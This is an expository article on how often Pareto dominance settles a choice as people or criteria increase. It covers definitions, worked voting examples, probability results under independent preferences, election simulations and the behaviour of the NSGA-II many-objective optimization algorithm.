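# How often Pareto dominance settles a choice as people and criteria multiply

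## What Pareto dominance is and what it means for it to settle a choice

Pareto dominance is a way to compare options when rankings may differ between people or criteria. One option dominates another when it ranks no lower for any person or criterion and higher for at least one. The idea is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian economist and engineer. Economists use it to judge policies, voting theorists to judge elections, and engineers to sort designs that trade cost against speed or safety.

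Pareto dominance is appealing because it requires only each person's ranking of the options. Nobody has to measure how strongly people feel or weigh one person's gain against another's loss. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999) explains why economists adopted it. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others persuaded them that comparing utility between people had no scientific basis, so from the 1940s a "new welfare economics" relied on the Pareto comparison as its one basic test of social improvement.

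Pareto dominance cannot rank two options if even one person disagrees with the rest about which is better. Researchers dispute how often that happens as groups grow, partly because they use the same name for different questions.

### Definitions

Let n be the number of people or criteria and m the number of options. (Writers on optimization often use m for the number of criteria instead.)

Pareto dominance comes in three strengths. Option a weakly dominates option b if nobody ranks a below b, even if everyone is indifferent between them. Option a dominates b if, in addition, at least one person ranks a above b. Option a strictly dominates b if everyone ranks a above b. In symbols, let u<sub>i</sub>(a) be any score that is higher the more person i likes a. Then a dominates b when u<sub>i</sub>(a) ≥ u<sub>i</sub>(b) for every i and u<sub>i</sub>(a) > u<sub>i</sub>(b) for at least one i.

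Suppose two of three colleagues do not care which of two meeting rooms they get, and the third prefers the larger. The larger room then dominates the smaller one, but not strictly. If nobody is ever indifferent between two options, all three versions of dominance are equivalent.

Writers use the word "strict" in different ways. Emmerich and Deutz (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, reserve it for an option that is better on every criterion, as above. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, note that some writers call ordinary dominance "strict" to distinguish it from weak dominance. In voting theory, the "Weak Pareto" condition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) is about strict dominance. It requires the group's ranking to put x above y if everyone strictly prefers x to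 y. The condition is called "weak" because it applies only when nobody is indifferent between the two.

Three more terms follow from the definition of dominance.

- A comparable pair is two options of which one dominates the other. Two options are incomparable if some people prefer the first and others the second.
- An undominated option is one that no other available option dominates. Many authors call it Pareto-optimal.
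- A Pareto improvement is a change from the present state, the status quo, to an option that dominates it.

A status quo is therefore undominated exactly when no Pareto improvement on it is available, which economists call Pareto efficiency. As Sen stresses, the criterion does not depend on who has how much, so a very unequal state can be Pareto efficient.

### An example to check by hand

Three people, Ines, Jon and Kim, rank four options.

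| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | b | a | d | c |
| Jon | c | b | a | d |
| Kim | a | d | c | b |

Four options make six pairs. All three people put a above d, so a dominates d. On each of the other five pairs somebody dissents:

| Pair | Ines prefers | Jon prefers | Kim prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | b | b | a | incomparable |
| a and c | a | c | a | incomparable |
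| a and d | a | a | a | a dominates d |
| b and c | b | c | c | incomparable |
| b and d | b | b | d | incomparable |
| c and d | d | c | d | incomparable |

The rankings come from *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria decision aiding* (Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny, 2008), which uses them to show how a voting procedure common in parliaments can go wrong. The group votes between a and b, then between the winner and c, then between the winner of that vote and d. Option b beats a, c beats b, and d beats c, each time by two votes to one. The group ends up with d, the only option that dominance rules out, even though all three members prefer a to d.

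If incomparable options counted as tied, ties would not always carry over from one pair to the next. In the example, option a would tie with b, and b would tie with d, yet a beats d. Allan Gibbard studied rules that allow such ties but keep Kenneth Arrow's other conditions for a reasonable voting rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proved that every such rule gives each member of some group a veto over the collective ranking. Under Pareto dominance, that group includes everyone.

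### Why criteria can stand in for people

The definition is the same whether a ranking of the options comes from a person or from a criterion such as price. Dominance is the agreement among those rankings. *Do Additional Objectives Make a Problem Harder?* (Brockhoff, Klein and colleagues, 2007) states that the weak dominance relation for a set of criteria is the intersection of the relations for the single criteria. This means one option weakly dominates another on the whole set only if it does so on every criterion.

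Emmerich and Deutz illustrate this with cars. A buyer who cares only about price and top speed chooses among a VW Beetle (3,000 euros, 120 km/h), a BMW (50,000 euros, 210 km/h), a Lincoln limousine (60,000 euros, 130 km/h) and a Ferrari (100,000 euros, 232 km/h). The BMW dominates the Lincoln because it is both cheaper and faster. In every other pair, the cheaper car is slower. Only one of the six pairs is therefore comparable, the same count as with Ines, Jon and Kim.

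Bouyssou and colleagues describe moving between social choice and multicriterion decision-making by replacing "voter" with "criterion" and "candidate" with "action". They credit the link to Arrow and Raynaud, in *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making*, and others have since used it. For example, *Alternative versions of the global competitive industrial performance ranking* (2016) treats eight industrial indicators as "virtual voters" and combines them by methods from voting theory. Boehmer and Wittmann (2025) treat each objective as a voter in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization*.

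The philosopher Susan Hurley has objected to one use of the analogy, pointing out that a moral criterion can rank given options only one way, whereas a person might have ranked them differently. Her point matters for results like Arrow's, which assume that a voting rule must work for every combination of rankings people could have. It does not affect dominance within one table, where the rankings are fixed.

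Dominance considers only how the options rank on each criterion, even when the criterion, like price, also measures how much they differ. The BMW costs half as much as the Ferrari and is about a tenth slower. Many buyers would find that an easy choice, but the two cars are incomparable under dominance.

### What one more person does

In a group where nobody is indifferent between any two options, a and b are incomparable if at least one member prefers a and at least one prefers b. Those members still disagree after somebody joins, so the pair stays incomparable whatever the newcomer prefers. If a dominates b, the pair stays comparable only if the newcomer also prefers a. Adding a person can therefore reduce the number of comparable pairs but cannot increase it.

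In the example, the number of comparable pairs shrinks as people are added. With Ines alone, all six pairs are comparable because her ranking orders every pair. Jon agrees with her on three of them (b over a, b over d, a over d), and Kim agrees with both of them only on a over d. A fourth person might also rank a over d, or might disagree and leave no pair comparable.

How many comparable pairs a new person or criterion removes depends on which ones are already included. Someone who ranks the options the same way as an existing member removes none, while two people with exactly opposite rankings leave no comparable pairs. Brockhoff and colleagues give an example with three options and three criteria where the order of adding criteria matters. The first two criteria leave one comparable pair, and the third removes it. But the first and third criteria rank the options in opposite orders, so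 starting with those two leaves no comparable pairs, and adding the second changes nothing.

Ties are the exception, because if every existing member is indifferent between a and b, a newcomer who prefers a turns the tie into a comparable pair. Ties are also an exception to Emmerich and Deutz's claim that an undominated option stays undominated when one adds a criterion. Two options that tie on every existing criterion can both be undominated, and a new criterion that separates them makes one dominate the other. The claim holds in all other cases, including their example of the cars. If the buyer also wants a long car, the eight-metre Lincoln beats the BMW on length, so the BMW no longer dominates it and all four cars are undominated.

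### Four questions about the same rankings

"How often does dominance settle a choice?" can mean at least four things.

1. What share of the pairs of options is comparable?
2. What share of the options is undominated?
3. Does some available option improve on the status quo for everyone?
4. Does one option dominate all the others?

For Ines, Jon and Kim, a and d are the only comparable pair of the six. All three prefer a to d, so everyone gains if the group moves from d to a. No move from a, b or c is better for all three, so these options are undominated. No option dominates all the others, so dominance rules out d but doesn't settle the choice among a, b and c.

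When nobody is indifferent between options, any option that somebody ranks first is undominated, because that person would object to every replacement. In the example, each of the three people has a different favourite, so a, b and c are all undominated. It also follows that one option can dominate all the others only if everyone ranks it first. This condition is very demanding, though it doesn't restrict how people rank the remaining options.

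In larger examples, dominance can rank most pairs of options and still not pick a winner. Bouyssou and colleagues describe an election with 100 voters and 26 candidates, a to z. Fifty-one voters rank the candidates in alphabetical order. The other 49 put z first and a last, and keep b to y in alphabetical order between them. All the voters agree about every pair drawn from b to y, so dominance ranks 276 of the 325 pairs. It eliminates 23 candidates but cannot choose among a, b and z, because the voters disagree about every pair of those three.

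If two people share a favourite among 26 options but rank the other 25 in opposite orders, they agree on only 25 of the 325 pairs. Pareto dominance still settles their choice, because both prefer the favourite to every other option.

| | Ines, Jon and Kim | 100 voters, 26 candidates | Two people with one shared favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable pairs | 1 of 6 (17%) | 276 of 325 (85%) | 25 of 325 (8%) |
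| Undominated options | 3 of 4 | 3 of 26 | 1 of 26 |
| Can everyone gain on the status quo? | Only from d | From any candidate except a, b and z | From any option except the favourite |
| Does one option dominate all the others? | No | No | Yes |

A high share of comparable pairs is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for dominance to settle a choice. *Characterization of the Pareto social choice correspondence* (2018) also separates the two. It studies the rule that turns people's rankings into a set of undominated options, and distinguishes it from the rule that turns those rankings into a group preference over pairs.

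Which options are undominated also depends on what else is available, even though the comparison between any two options does not. In Emmerich and Deutz's example, the BMW is silver. If a buyer rules out silver cars, the Lincoln becomes undominated, although its price and speed haven't changed.

### Four views

The most pessimistic view is that dominance almost never settles a choice in a large group, because somebody nearly always dissents. People who hold this view usually mean that there are few pairs of options in which one dominates the other, and sometimes that nearly every option is undominated.

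Others reply that dominance remains useful because people's preferences overlap. They also ask about comparable pairs, but use actual rankings instead of independent ones. In a recent example from AI training, *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's answers to coding tasks, eight at a time, by Pareto dominance over their test results. In every dataset and at every stage of training, at most about 1% of these groups had differing results but no answer that dominated another. A single comparable pair excludes a group from that 1%, so the figure does not mean that most pairs were comparable.

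A third view is that people can design improvements for everyone, for instance by compensating those who would otherwise lose. This requires only one new option that dominates the status quo, even if every other pair of options remains incomparable.

Finally, some would replace unanimity with a near-unanimity rule, which ranks a above b when at least a fixed share of people, such as 90% or 99%, prefer a. They want a decision, so they care most about whether one option beats all the others under this rule.

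## Why dominance almost never decides when preferences are independent

The independent-preferences model shows most clearly why dominance rarely settles a choice. Each of n people ranks m options at random, independently of everyone else, with all possible rankings equally likely. The model assumes no tendency to agree or disagree, and because everyone produces a full ranking, nobody is indifferent between two options.

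Voting theorists call the model "impartial culture", and Berchenko and Liu (2026), in *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture*, describe it as the standard benchmark. Probability theorists treat each option as a list of n random scores, one from each person. Jacobovic and Zuk (2023), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, note that an option's chance of being undominated is the same for every continuous distribution of scores, because ties then have probability zero and dominance depends only on the scores' order.

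### The share of comparable pairs

For any two options a and b, each person in the model independently prefers a with probability 1/2. All n people prefer a with probability (1/2)<sup>n</sup>, and all n prefer b with the same probability. The pair is comparable in either case, so the probability that it is comparable is 2 × 2<sup>−n</sup> = 2<sup>1−n</sup>.

| People (n) | Chance that a pair is comparable | As a percentage |
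|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 1 in 16 | 6.25% |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 1 in 524,288 | 0.0002% |
| 30 | 1 in 536,870,912 | 0.0000002% |

Each additional person halves the share of pairs that dominance settles. The number of options does not affect this share, because every pair has the same chance of being comparable.

These are averages. For three people and four options, the model predicts 1.5 comparable pairs out of six, while Ines, Jon and Kim had one. Individual groups vary a good deal because the pairs are linked. If everyone prefers a to b and b to c, everyone must also prefer a to c. These links do not change the average share.

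### The chance of a favourite shared by everyone

Dominance picks a single winner only if everyone ranks the same option first. With m options, each of the other n − 1 people shares the first person's favourite with probability 1/m, so the chance that all n people have the same favourite is (1/m)<sup>n−1</sup>.

The chance that everyone has the same favourite is 1 in 16 for three people and four options, and 1 in 10,000 for five people and ten options. With five people, about one pair of options in 16 is still comparable, meaning that everyone prefers the same one. Adding options makes a shared favourite less likely but doesn't change the share of comparable pairs. If settling a choice means identifying the winner, then under this model dominance usually fails even for small committees with short lists.

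### How many options remain undominated

Dominance may still shorten the list. To find the expected number of undominated options, we first calculate the probability that no other option dominates a given option, a.

Choose any k of the other options. All k of them dominate a exactly when every person ranks a last among those k + 1 options. Each person does so with probability 1/(k + 1), so all n do so with probability 1/(k + 1)<sup>n</sup>. Adding up the chances that each single option dominates a would count some cases more than once, because several options can dominate a together. The standard correction, called inclusion–exclusion, subtracts the terms for pairs of dominating options, adds back those for triples, and so on. Multiplying the resulting probability by m gives the expected number of undominated options, U(m, n):

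U(m, n) = C(m,1)/1<sup>n−1</sup> − C(m,2)/2<sup>n−1</sup> + C(m,3)/3<sup>n−1</sup> − … ± C(m,m)/m<sup>n−1</sup>

U(m, n) is the sum over i from 1 to m of (−1)<sup>i+1</sup> C(m,i)/i<sup>n−1</sup>, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i options from m. For three people and four options, this gives 4 − 6/4 + 4/9 − 1/16, or about 2.9 undominated options on average. Ines, Jon and Kim had three, which is close to typical.

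The formula is exact but awkward to compute. With two people and 200 options, individual terms reach about 10<sup>57</sup> and must cancel to leave a total of 5.9. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps too few digits for this. Jacobovic and Zuk warn about the problem and use a recurrence instead:

U(m, n) = U(1, n−1)/1 + U(2, n−1)/2 + … + U(m, n−1)/m, with U(m, 1) = 1

The recurrence follows from listing the options in the nth person's order of preference. Only options above the jth one can dominate it, so it is undominated exactly when none of them dominates it in the other n − 1 people's rankings. Those rankings are independent of the list order, so each of the first j options has the same chance of being undominated among those j by the other n − 1 people, U(j, n−1)/j. Adding these chances over all positions gives the recurrence.

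For two people, the recurrence gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which grows roughly like the natural logarithm, ln m. Each additional person adds another round of dividing each term by its position and summing, which raises the power of the logarithm by one. So for a fixed number of people, U(m, n) grows like (ln m)<sup>n−1</sup>/(n − 1)! as the list gets longer.

| People (n) | Comparable pairs among 200 options (of 19,900) | Undominated options of 200 | Growth formula for 200 options | Undominated options of 1,000 |
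|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,950 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4,975 | 18 | 14 | 29 |
| 4 | 2,488 | 39 | 25 | 76 |
| 5 | 1,244 | 67 | 33 | 157 |
| 6 | 622 | 97 | 35 | 270 |
| 8 | 155 | 150 | 23 | 537 |
| 10 | 39 | 180 | 9 | 765 |

All entries are expected values. The growth formula applies to very long lists and a small, fixed number of people. It is useless for ten people and 200 options, where it gives 9 instead of 180.

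The table also shows that dominance can still rule out many options. Three people with unrelated tastes can expect to discard 971 of 1,000 options without anyone objecting. For any fixed group, the undominated share of the list falls towards zero as the list grows. Even with ten people, when one option dominates the other in only one pair in 512, the group can discard about 20 of 200 options. This is because each option has 199 others that might dominate it.

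Mathematicians worked out these results in several separate literatures. Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel's *On the distribution of the number of admissible points* (1966) established the growth rate for a fixed number of people. It also showed that, for any fixed r, the expected number of options dominated by exactly r others grows at the same rate. In computer science, Jon Bentley, H. T. Kung, Mario Schkolnick and C. D. Thompson were looking for fast ways to find the undominated items in a list, which is easier when there are few of them. Their *On the Average Number of Maxima in a Set of Vectors and Applications* (1978) derived a recurrence for the average and used it to show that, for fixed n, the average grows no faster than a constant times (ln m)<sup>n−1</sup>.

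O'Neill (1981) returned to groups of people in *The Number of Outcomes in the Pareto-Optimal Set of Discrete Bargaining Games*. He modeled n players bargaining over m outcomes, with all rankings equally likely and no ties, and approximated the expected number of outcomes that remain after the players rule out every dominated one. This number measures how much the players have left to bargain over once they have taken every gain that nobody opposes.

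### When almost nothing is dominated

These results all assume a fixed number of people and a growing list of options. The pessimistic view is about large groups, so we also need to let the number of people grow and ask how many it takes before dominance rules out no options.

A rough answer needs only the share of comparable pairs. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of options, and each is comparable with probability 2<sup>1−n</sup>. The expected number of comparable pairs is their product:

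m(m − 1)/2 × 2<sup>1−n</sup> = m(m − 1)/2<sup>n</sup>

The expected number of comparable pairs is about 1 when 2<sup>n</sup> is about m<sup>2</sup>, or n is about 2 log<sub>2</sub> m. Many pairs are comparable if there are far fewer people than this, and probably none are if there are far more. Doubling the number of options adds 1 to log<sub>2</sub> m, so it raises this threshold by only two people.

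For 1,000 options, the threshold 2 log<sub>2</sub> m is 19.9. With 20 people, an expected 999,000/1,048,576, or about 0.95, of the 499,500 pairs are comparable, so on average at least 999 options are undominated. With 25 people, the chance that any option is dominated is below 3%. For a million options, the threshold is 39.9, and with 40 people the expected number of comparable pairs is about 0.91 out of roughly 500 billion.

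If the number of people is n = 2 log<sub>2</sub> m + c, then c is the distance from this threshold. Ilienko and Jin (2026) proved in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* that as m grows with c fixed, the number of dominated options approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 2<sup>−c</sup>. The Poisson distribution describes how many of a large number of rare, nearly independent events occur. Its mean matches the rough calculation, since m(m − 1)/2<sup>n</sup> is close to 2<sup>−c</sup>.

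The chance that no option is dominated is then about e<sup>−1/2<sup>c</sup></sup>, where c is the number of people above the threshold. With three people fewer than the threshold, the expected number of dominated options is 8 and the chance of having none is about 0.03%. That chance rises to 37% at the threshold, 88% with three people above it, and 97% with five above it. For very long lists, adding about eight people takes a group from almost certainly having a dominated option to probably having none, however many options there are.

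Counting pairs is not enough to prove this, because one option can belong to several comparable pairs, and those pairs are not independent. Ilienko and Jin show that such overlaps become negligible. For example, the chance that one option dominates two given others is 3<sup>−n</sup>, since each person must rank it first among the three. Near the threshold, this chance is about m<sup>−3.17</sup>. There are fewer than m<sup>3</sup> such triples, so the expected number of overlaps of this kind goes to zero.

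It does so slowly, since m<sup>3</sup> × m<sup>−3.17</sup> shrinks only like m<sup>−0.17</sup>. For 1,000 options and 20 people, inclusion–exclusion puts the expected number of dominated options between 0.81 and 0.95. This is a little below the Poisson limit, but the threshold is still a good guide at this size.

Ilienko and Jin also find that the last dominated options lie, on average, only two-thirds of the way down each person's ranking, which is where the worse of two randomly chosen options would lie. Near the threshold, then, dominance removes an option that happened to rank below one particular rival for every person, rather than one that everyone hates. Many options with worse average ranks stay on the list because no single rival beats them for everyone.

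### When a typical option becomes undominated

As the number of people grows, most options become undominated well before all of them do. Jacobovic and Zuk proved that, as the number of options m grows, the chance that a given option is undominated goes to 1 if the number of people n grows faster than ln m, and to 0 if n grows more slowly. For 1,000 options, ln m is 6.9, and the exact calculation gives 401 undominated options with seven people and 537 with eight.

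| Options (m) | People at which a typical option becomes undominated (ln m) | People at which nearly every option is undominated (2 log<sub>2</sub> m) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 13.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 39.9 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 20.7 | 59.8 |

The two thresholds differ by a constant factor of about 2.9, but as Ilienko and Jin point out, they do not contradict each other. If 99.9% of a million options are undominated, an option picked at random is very likely to be undominated, but 1,000 are still dominated.

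The gap exists because most cases of dominance involve a few unpopular options that are each dominated by several others. With ten people and 1,000 options, each option is dominated by about one other on average (999/1,024). Yet about 765 options are not dominated at all, so the remaining 235 are dominated by about four others each.

Jacobovic and Zuk's proof relies on the same unevenness. Suppose an option lies a fraction x<sub>i</sub> of the way down person i's ranking. The probability that everyone prefers a randomly chosen rival is x<sub>1</sub> × x<sub>2</sub> × … × x<sub>n</sub>. Each x<sub>i</sub> averages 1/2, so the product averages 2<sup>−n</sup>, but the few options that everyone ranks low raise this average. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the ln x<sub>i</sub>, each of which averages −1, so for most options the product is near e<sup>−n</sup>, much smaller than 2<sup>−n</sup>.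 A typical option is therefore dominated by about m × e<sup>−n</sup> rivals on average, which is less than one when n exceeds ln m.

Jacobovic and Zuk report an approximation by Hsien-Kuei Hwang for the undominated share when n is near ln m. The share is roughly Φ((n − ln m)/√(ln m)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. It is therefore about one half at n = ln m and rises over a range of n whose width grows like √(ln m). The approximation is still rough at 1,000 options, where it gives 51% for seven people and the exact share is 40%.

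Coarser scores change the threshold but don't eliminate it. If each person gives each option a thumbs up or a thumbs down with equal probability, and an option counts as beaten even by a rival with identical scores, the threshold is about 2.9 ln m by Jacobovic and Zuk's theorem.

Their threshold also applies to whether a group can improve on the status quo. If the status quo is a typical option, a Pareto improvement on it exists about 23% of the time with ten people and 1,000 options, but less than 0.1% of the time with 20 people. Those 20 people would need on the order of e<sup>20</sup> options, or about half a billion, for a roughly even chance of an improvement. Improvement would be easier if most people disliked the status quo, and harder if it had survived earlier attempts to improve on it.

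The higher threshold implies that a group of n people needs about 2<sup>n/2</sup> options to expect a single comparable pair. That is about 10<sup>15</sup> for 100 people and a 151-digit number of options for 1,000 people. No town or country could write a list that long, so the pessimistic view is right about all four questions for large groups with independent preferences.

### What voting simulations found

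Simulations of elections show the same decline. In *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems*, Pandit and Cutrone (2023) tested 13 voting rules with three to six options and between 3 and 10,000 voters, generating 10,000 sets of rankings for each setting. One test was unanimity (Weak Pareto), which requires a rule to rank a above b whenever every voter does. A rule can fail this test only when the election contains a comparable pair, which they call a "Pareto pair".

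The table gives their failure rates for plurality voting, which ranks options by how many voters put them first. The last column follows from 2<sup>1−n</sup> and the 15 pairs among six options.

| Voters | Plurality failures, 3 options | Plurality failures, 6 options | Expected comparable pairs, 6 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.65% | 63.07% | 3.75 |
| 4 | 0.48% | 27.71% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.03 |
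| 30 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00000003 |

Pandit and Cutrone attribute the decline in plurality's failure rate to the growing rarity of Pareto pairs. That is part of the explanation, but the rate also depends on how many options get no first-place votes. Three voters can put at most three of six options first, so at least three options tie at zero. If all three voters agree on the order of any two of these, plurality fails because it ranks them equally. With more voters, fewer options tie at zero, so failures would become rarer even if Pareto pairs did not. With six options and ten voters, roughly 3% of elections should contain a Pareto pair, but plurality failed in only 0.04%.

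With three options, plurality fails to rank an option above one it dominates exactly when all voters submit the same ranking. If everyone prefers a to b, then b gets no first-place votes, so plurality fails to rank a above b only if a gets none either. Everyone must then rank the third option first, a second and b third. There are six possible rankings, so under the independent-preferences model the chance that all n voters submit the same one is 6<sup>1−n</sup>, or 2.8% for three voters and 0.46% for four. These figures are close to the simulated failure rates of 2.65% and 0.48%.

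### The assumption that carries the result

Pandit and Cutrone ran the same elections under a second model, and the comparison shows that the results depend heavily on what is assumed to be equally likely. In this model, impartial anonymous culture, a tally records how many voters hold each ranking, and every possible tally is equally likely. Ten voters can split among six rankings in 3,003 ways, and in six of those ways all ten hold the same ranking. The chance of identical rankings is therefore 6/3,003, or 0.2%, close to the 0.22% failure rate in the simulation. Under the independent-preferences model, it is about 1 in 10 million, or 20,000 times smaller. The second model seems as neutral as the first, but it makes lopsided electorates much more common, so learning one voter's ranking makes it likelier that the next voter shares it.

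Dougherty and Edward, in *The Probability of Sen's Liberal Paradox*, counted unanimously ranked pairs in a model of political positions. They placed 50 options and each voter's ideal point at random in a square, and assumed that voters prefer options closer to their ideal. With three voters, an average of about 432 of the 1,225 pairs were unanimously ranked, compared with 306 if preferences were independent. With 41 voters, the average fell to 3.7 pairs, or 0.3%. Dominance was then rare, but still far more common than under independence, where the formula 2<sup>1−n</sup>, applied to 1,225 pairs, predicts an average of about one billionth of a pair.

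In that model, the voters' ideal points are independent of one another, but the options are not equally appealing. An option near the middle of the square is closer to most voters than one in a corner, so most voters prefer it. The halving at each step in the table of comparable pairs requires each person's preferences to be drawn separately and every pair to divide the population evenly, so that the next person is as likely to disagree with the group as to agree.

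Shared tastes make dominance more likely to settle a choice, but opposed interests can make it even less likely than independence does. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (Chen, Hwang and Tsai, 2018) compares two typical cases for a long list of m options and a fixed number n of criteria. When scores on different criteria are roughly independent, the number of undominated options grows like a power of ln m. When high scores on one criterion tend to go with low scores on another, it grows like m<sup>1−1/n</sup>. With two criteria and a million options, this is the difference between ln m, which is about 14, and √m, which is 1,000, before allowing for constant factors. Independence is therefore not the worst case for dominance when there are only a few criteria, and criteria such as price and quality often conflict.

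Independent preferences also make other decision rules indecisive. Berchenko and Liu study the Smith set, the smallest group of options that each beat every option outside it in a majority vote. For any fixed odd number of voters of at least three, the chance that this set contains every option approaches 1 as the number of options grows. Majority comparisons then rule nothing out, and the set even includes options that everyone ranks below some other option, as it does for Ines, Jon and Kim. With three voters and a long list, dominance does better because it discards nearly every option. So some of the indecision that people blame on unanimity comes from assuming that preferences have no common pattern.

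The arithmetic behind the pessimistic view is correct, but it assumes that each person is equally likely to prefer either option in any pair, independently of everyone else. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) notes that researchers consider this assumption highly unrealistic. It cites work by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues, who argued that the model significantly underestimates how often one option beats every other by majority vote. Pandit and Cutrone caution that less uniform preferences may give different failure rates.

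## What many-objective optimization found when criteria were added

Many search programs in optimization use dominance to decide which options to keep. Researchers in the field call criteria "objectives", and they usually call a problem with more than three a many-objective problem. When they added objectives to problems that these programs had handled well, the programs often slowed down or stopped improving. Most researchers blamed the shortage of pairs in which one option dominates the other. Later proofs showed that another part of the program caused one well-known failure, so the early experiments are weaker evidence against dominance than they first seemed.

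### How NSGA-II uses dominance

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of options, creates new ones by randomly changing or combining them, and selects the best for the next round, or generation. NSGA-II (non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm II) is an evolutionary algorithm for problems with several criteria, and it selects options mainly by dominance. Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published it in 2002, and *Optimal Distribution of Solutions for Crowding Distance on Linear Pareto Fronts* (2025) still describes it as the best-known and most frequently used algorithm in its field.

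With a population of 100, each generation has four steps:

1. The algorithm creates 100 new options and merges them with the 100 old ones.
2. It sorts the 200 options into layers. The undominated options form the top layer. After setting these aside, it looks for the undominated options among the rest, which form the next layer, and so on.
3. It fills the next population with whole layers, from the top down, until a layer no longer fits.
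4. From that layer, it takes the options with the largest crowding distance, which is meant to measure how isolated an option is.

NSGA-II computes crowding distance by sorting the layer by each criterion in turn. For each option, it takes the gap between the option's two neighbours in the sorted list, divides it by the criterion's full range, and adds up the results for all criteria. Options at either end of a list get an infinite distance. NSGA-II uses these distances to spread the population along the Pareto front, the set of score combinations that Pareto-optimal options achieve.

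Suppose the top three layers hold 40, 35 and 50 options, and NSGA-II has to select 100. It takes all 75 options in the first two layers by dominance, then uses crowding distance to choose 25 of the 50 in the third.

Now suppose the top layer holds 130 options. Sorting still eliminates the 70 dominated ones, but crowding distance alone determines which 30 of the other 130 to drop. NSGA-II normally favours parents from higher layers, but the 100 survivors all come from the same layer, so sorting can't help it choose among them. This happens whenever at least half of the merged population is undominated. If all 200 options are undominated, sorting eliminates none of them, and crowding distance alone guides the search.

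### The experiments that pointed to dominance

Ishibuchi, Tsukamoto and Nojima (2008) measured how soon this happens in *Evolutionary many-objective optimization*. They first generated 200 random lists of scores, for 2 to 20 criteria, and counted the undominated ones. About 20% were undominated with four criteria, and almost all with more than ten. The independent-preferences model gives nearly the same figures, 39 of 200 with four criteria and 180 of 200 with ten.

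They then ran NSGA-II on knapsack problems. The task was to choose from 500 items to make several totals as large as possible without exceeding weight limits. They used 2, 4, 6 and 8 criteria, a population of 100 and 100,000 generations, and ran each problem ten times. With four criteria, well over half the merged population was undominated after roughly the first 50 generations, compared with about 20% of the random lists.

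To track progress, Ishibuchi and colleagues added up each option's scores and recorded the highest sum in the population. This sum grew more slowly with more criteria, and very slowly with eight. With four and six criteria it first rose and then fell, so NSGA-II was discarding options with higher sums than any it kept. The sum rose quickly only while less than half of the merged population was undominated. After that, the algorithm mainly spread the population out.

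These results fit the idea that NSGA-II fails because dominance stops distinguishing between solutions. But a high undominated share can't be the whole explanation, because with only two criteria the share also stayed above one half for most of the search, yet the best sum did not fall back.

Ishibuchi and colleagues also found a hint that crowding distance was partly responsible. In their example, one option is good on all five criteria, and another is much worse on four but best on the fifth. Neither dominates the other, but NSGA-II ranks the second higher because it assigns an infinite crowding distance to any option that is best on a criterion. When they gave such extreme options a distance of zero instead, the best sum improved somewhat, most visibly with eight criteria, but the population became less varied.

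### Why searching raises the undominated share

Random options differ in overall quality, and the worst are easy to dominate, so a search removes them first. In the earlier car example, only the Lincoln is dominated on price and speed. Once the buyer crosses it off, the three remaining cars are all undominated. A new car that is cheaper but slower than the BMW may join the list, but it doesn't replace the BMW. Only a car that is at least as good on both criteria and better on one does that, and such cars become harder to find as the list improves.

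Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, cite experiments by Robin Purshouse and Peter Fleming. In those experiments, the share of undominated options quickly rose to 100% as the population evolved, and few new options dominated any existing one.

Selection also makes originally unrelated criteria conflict. Among options with about the same total score, those that do better on one criterion must do worse on others. The independent-preferences model therefore describes the start of a search better than its later stages, when the remaining options resemble the case of opposed criteria.

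### Adding criteria to a complete list

Allmendinger and colleagues examined every option in a problem to separate the effect of extra criteria from the effect of search. The options were the 1,024 possible strings of ten zeros and ones. For each criterion, they drew one random value for a zero and another for a one at each position, and an option's score was the average of its ten values. Fewer than 5% of options were Pareto-optimal with two criteria, about 50% with seven, and more than 99% with 20.

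They also derived the chance that no pair in a randomly chosen set is comparable. A single pair is incomparable with probability 1 − 2<sup>1−n</sup>, so the chance for k independently chosen pairs is (1 − 2<sup>1−n</sup>)<sup>k</sup>. For 1,000 pairs, this is about 14% with ten criteria and 94% with 15. Their simulations followed the formula closely. They attributed the small differences to chance correlations between the criteria.

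Small populations contain few dominated options even with only a handful of criteria. The table compares the measurements for ten random options with the independent-preferences model.

| Criteria (n) | Undominated share measured by Allmendinger and colleagues | Share in the independent-preferences model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 30% | 29% |
| 3 | about 50% | 51% |
| 4 | more than 70% | 69% |
| 6 | more than 90% | 89% |

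Pareto-optimal options also become less similar to one another as criteria are added. With few criteria, two Pareto-optimal strings differ in fewer positions than two random strings do. With more than 13 criteria, Allmendinger and colleagues found no such difference. An algorithm that combines parts of good options then has little information to use, because being Pareto-optimal no longer indicates which parts are good.

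This helps to explain a result by Knowles and Corne (2007) in *Quantifying the effects of objective space dimension in evolutionary multiobjective optimization*. They compared a well-known evolutionary algorithm with random search, which tries options without learning from earlier ones, on a problem where each criterion alone was fairly easy for an evolutionary algorithm. With ten criteria, random search still compared favourably across a range of correlations between criteria.

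They measured the fraction of the Pareto front that each method found, so a mediocre undominated option counted as much as an excellent one. If a large share of all options is Pareto-optimal, random sampling keeps finding new ones. The result shows that undominated options had become easy to find, but evolutionary search may still have been useful for finding options that a person would want.

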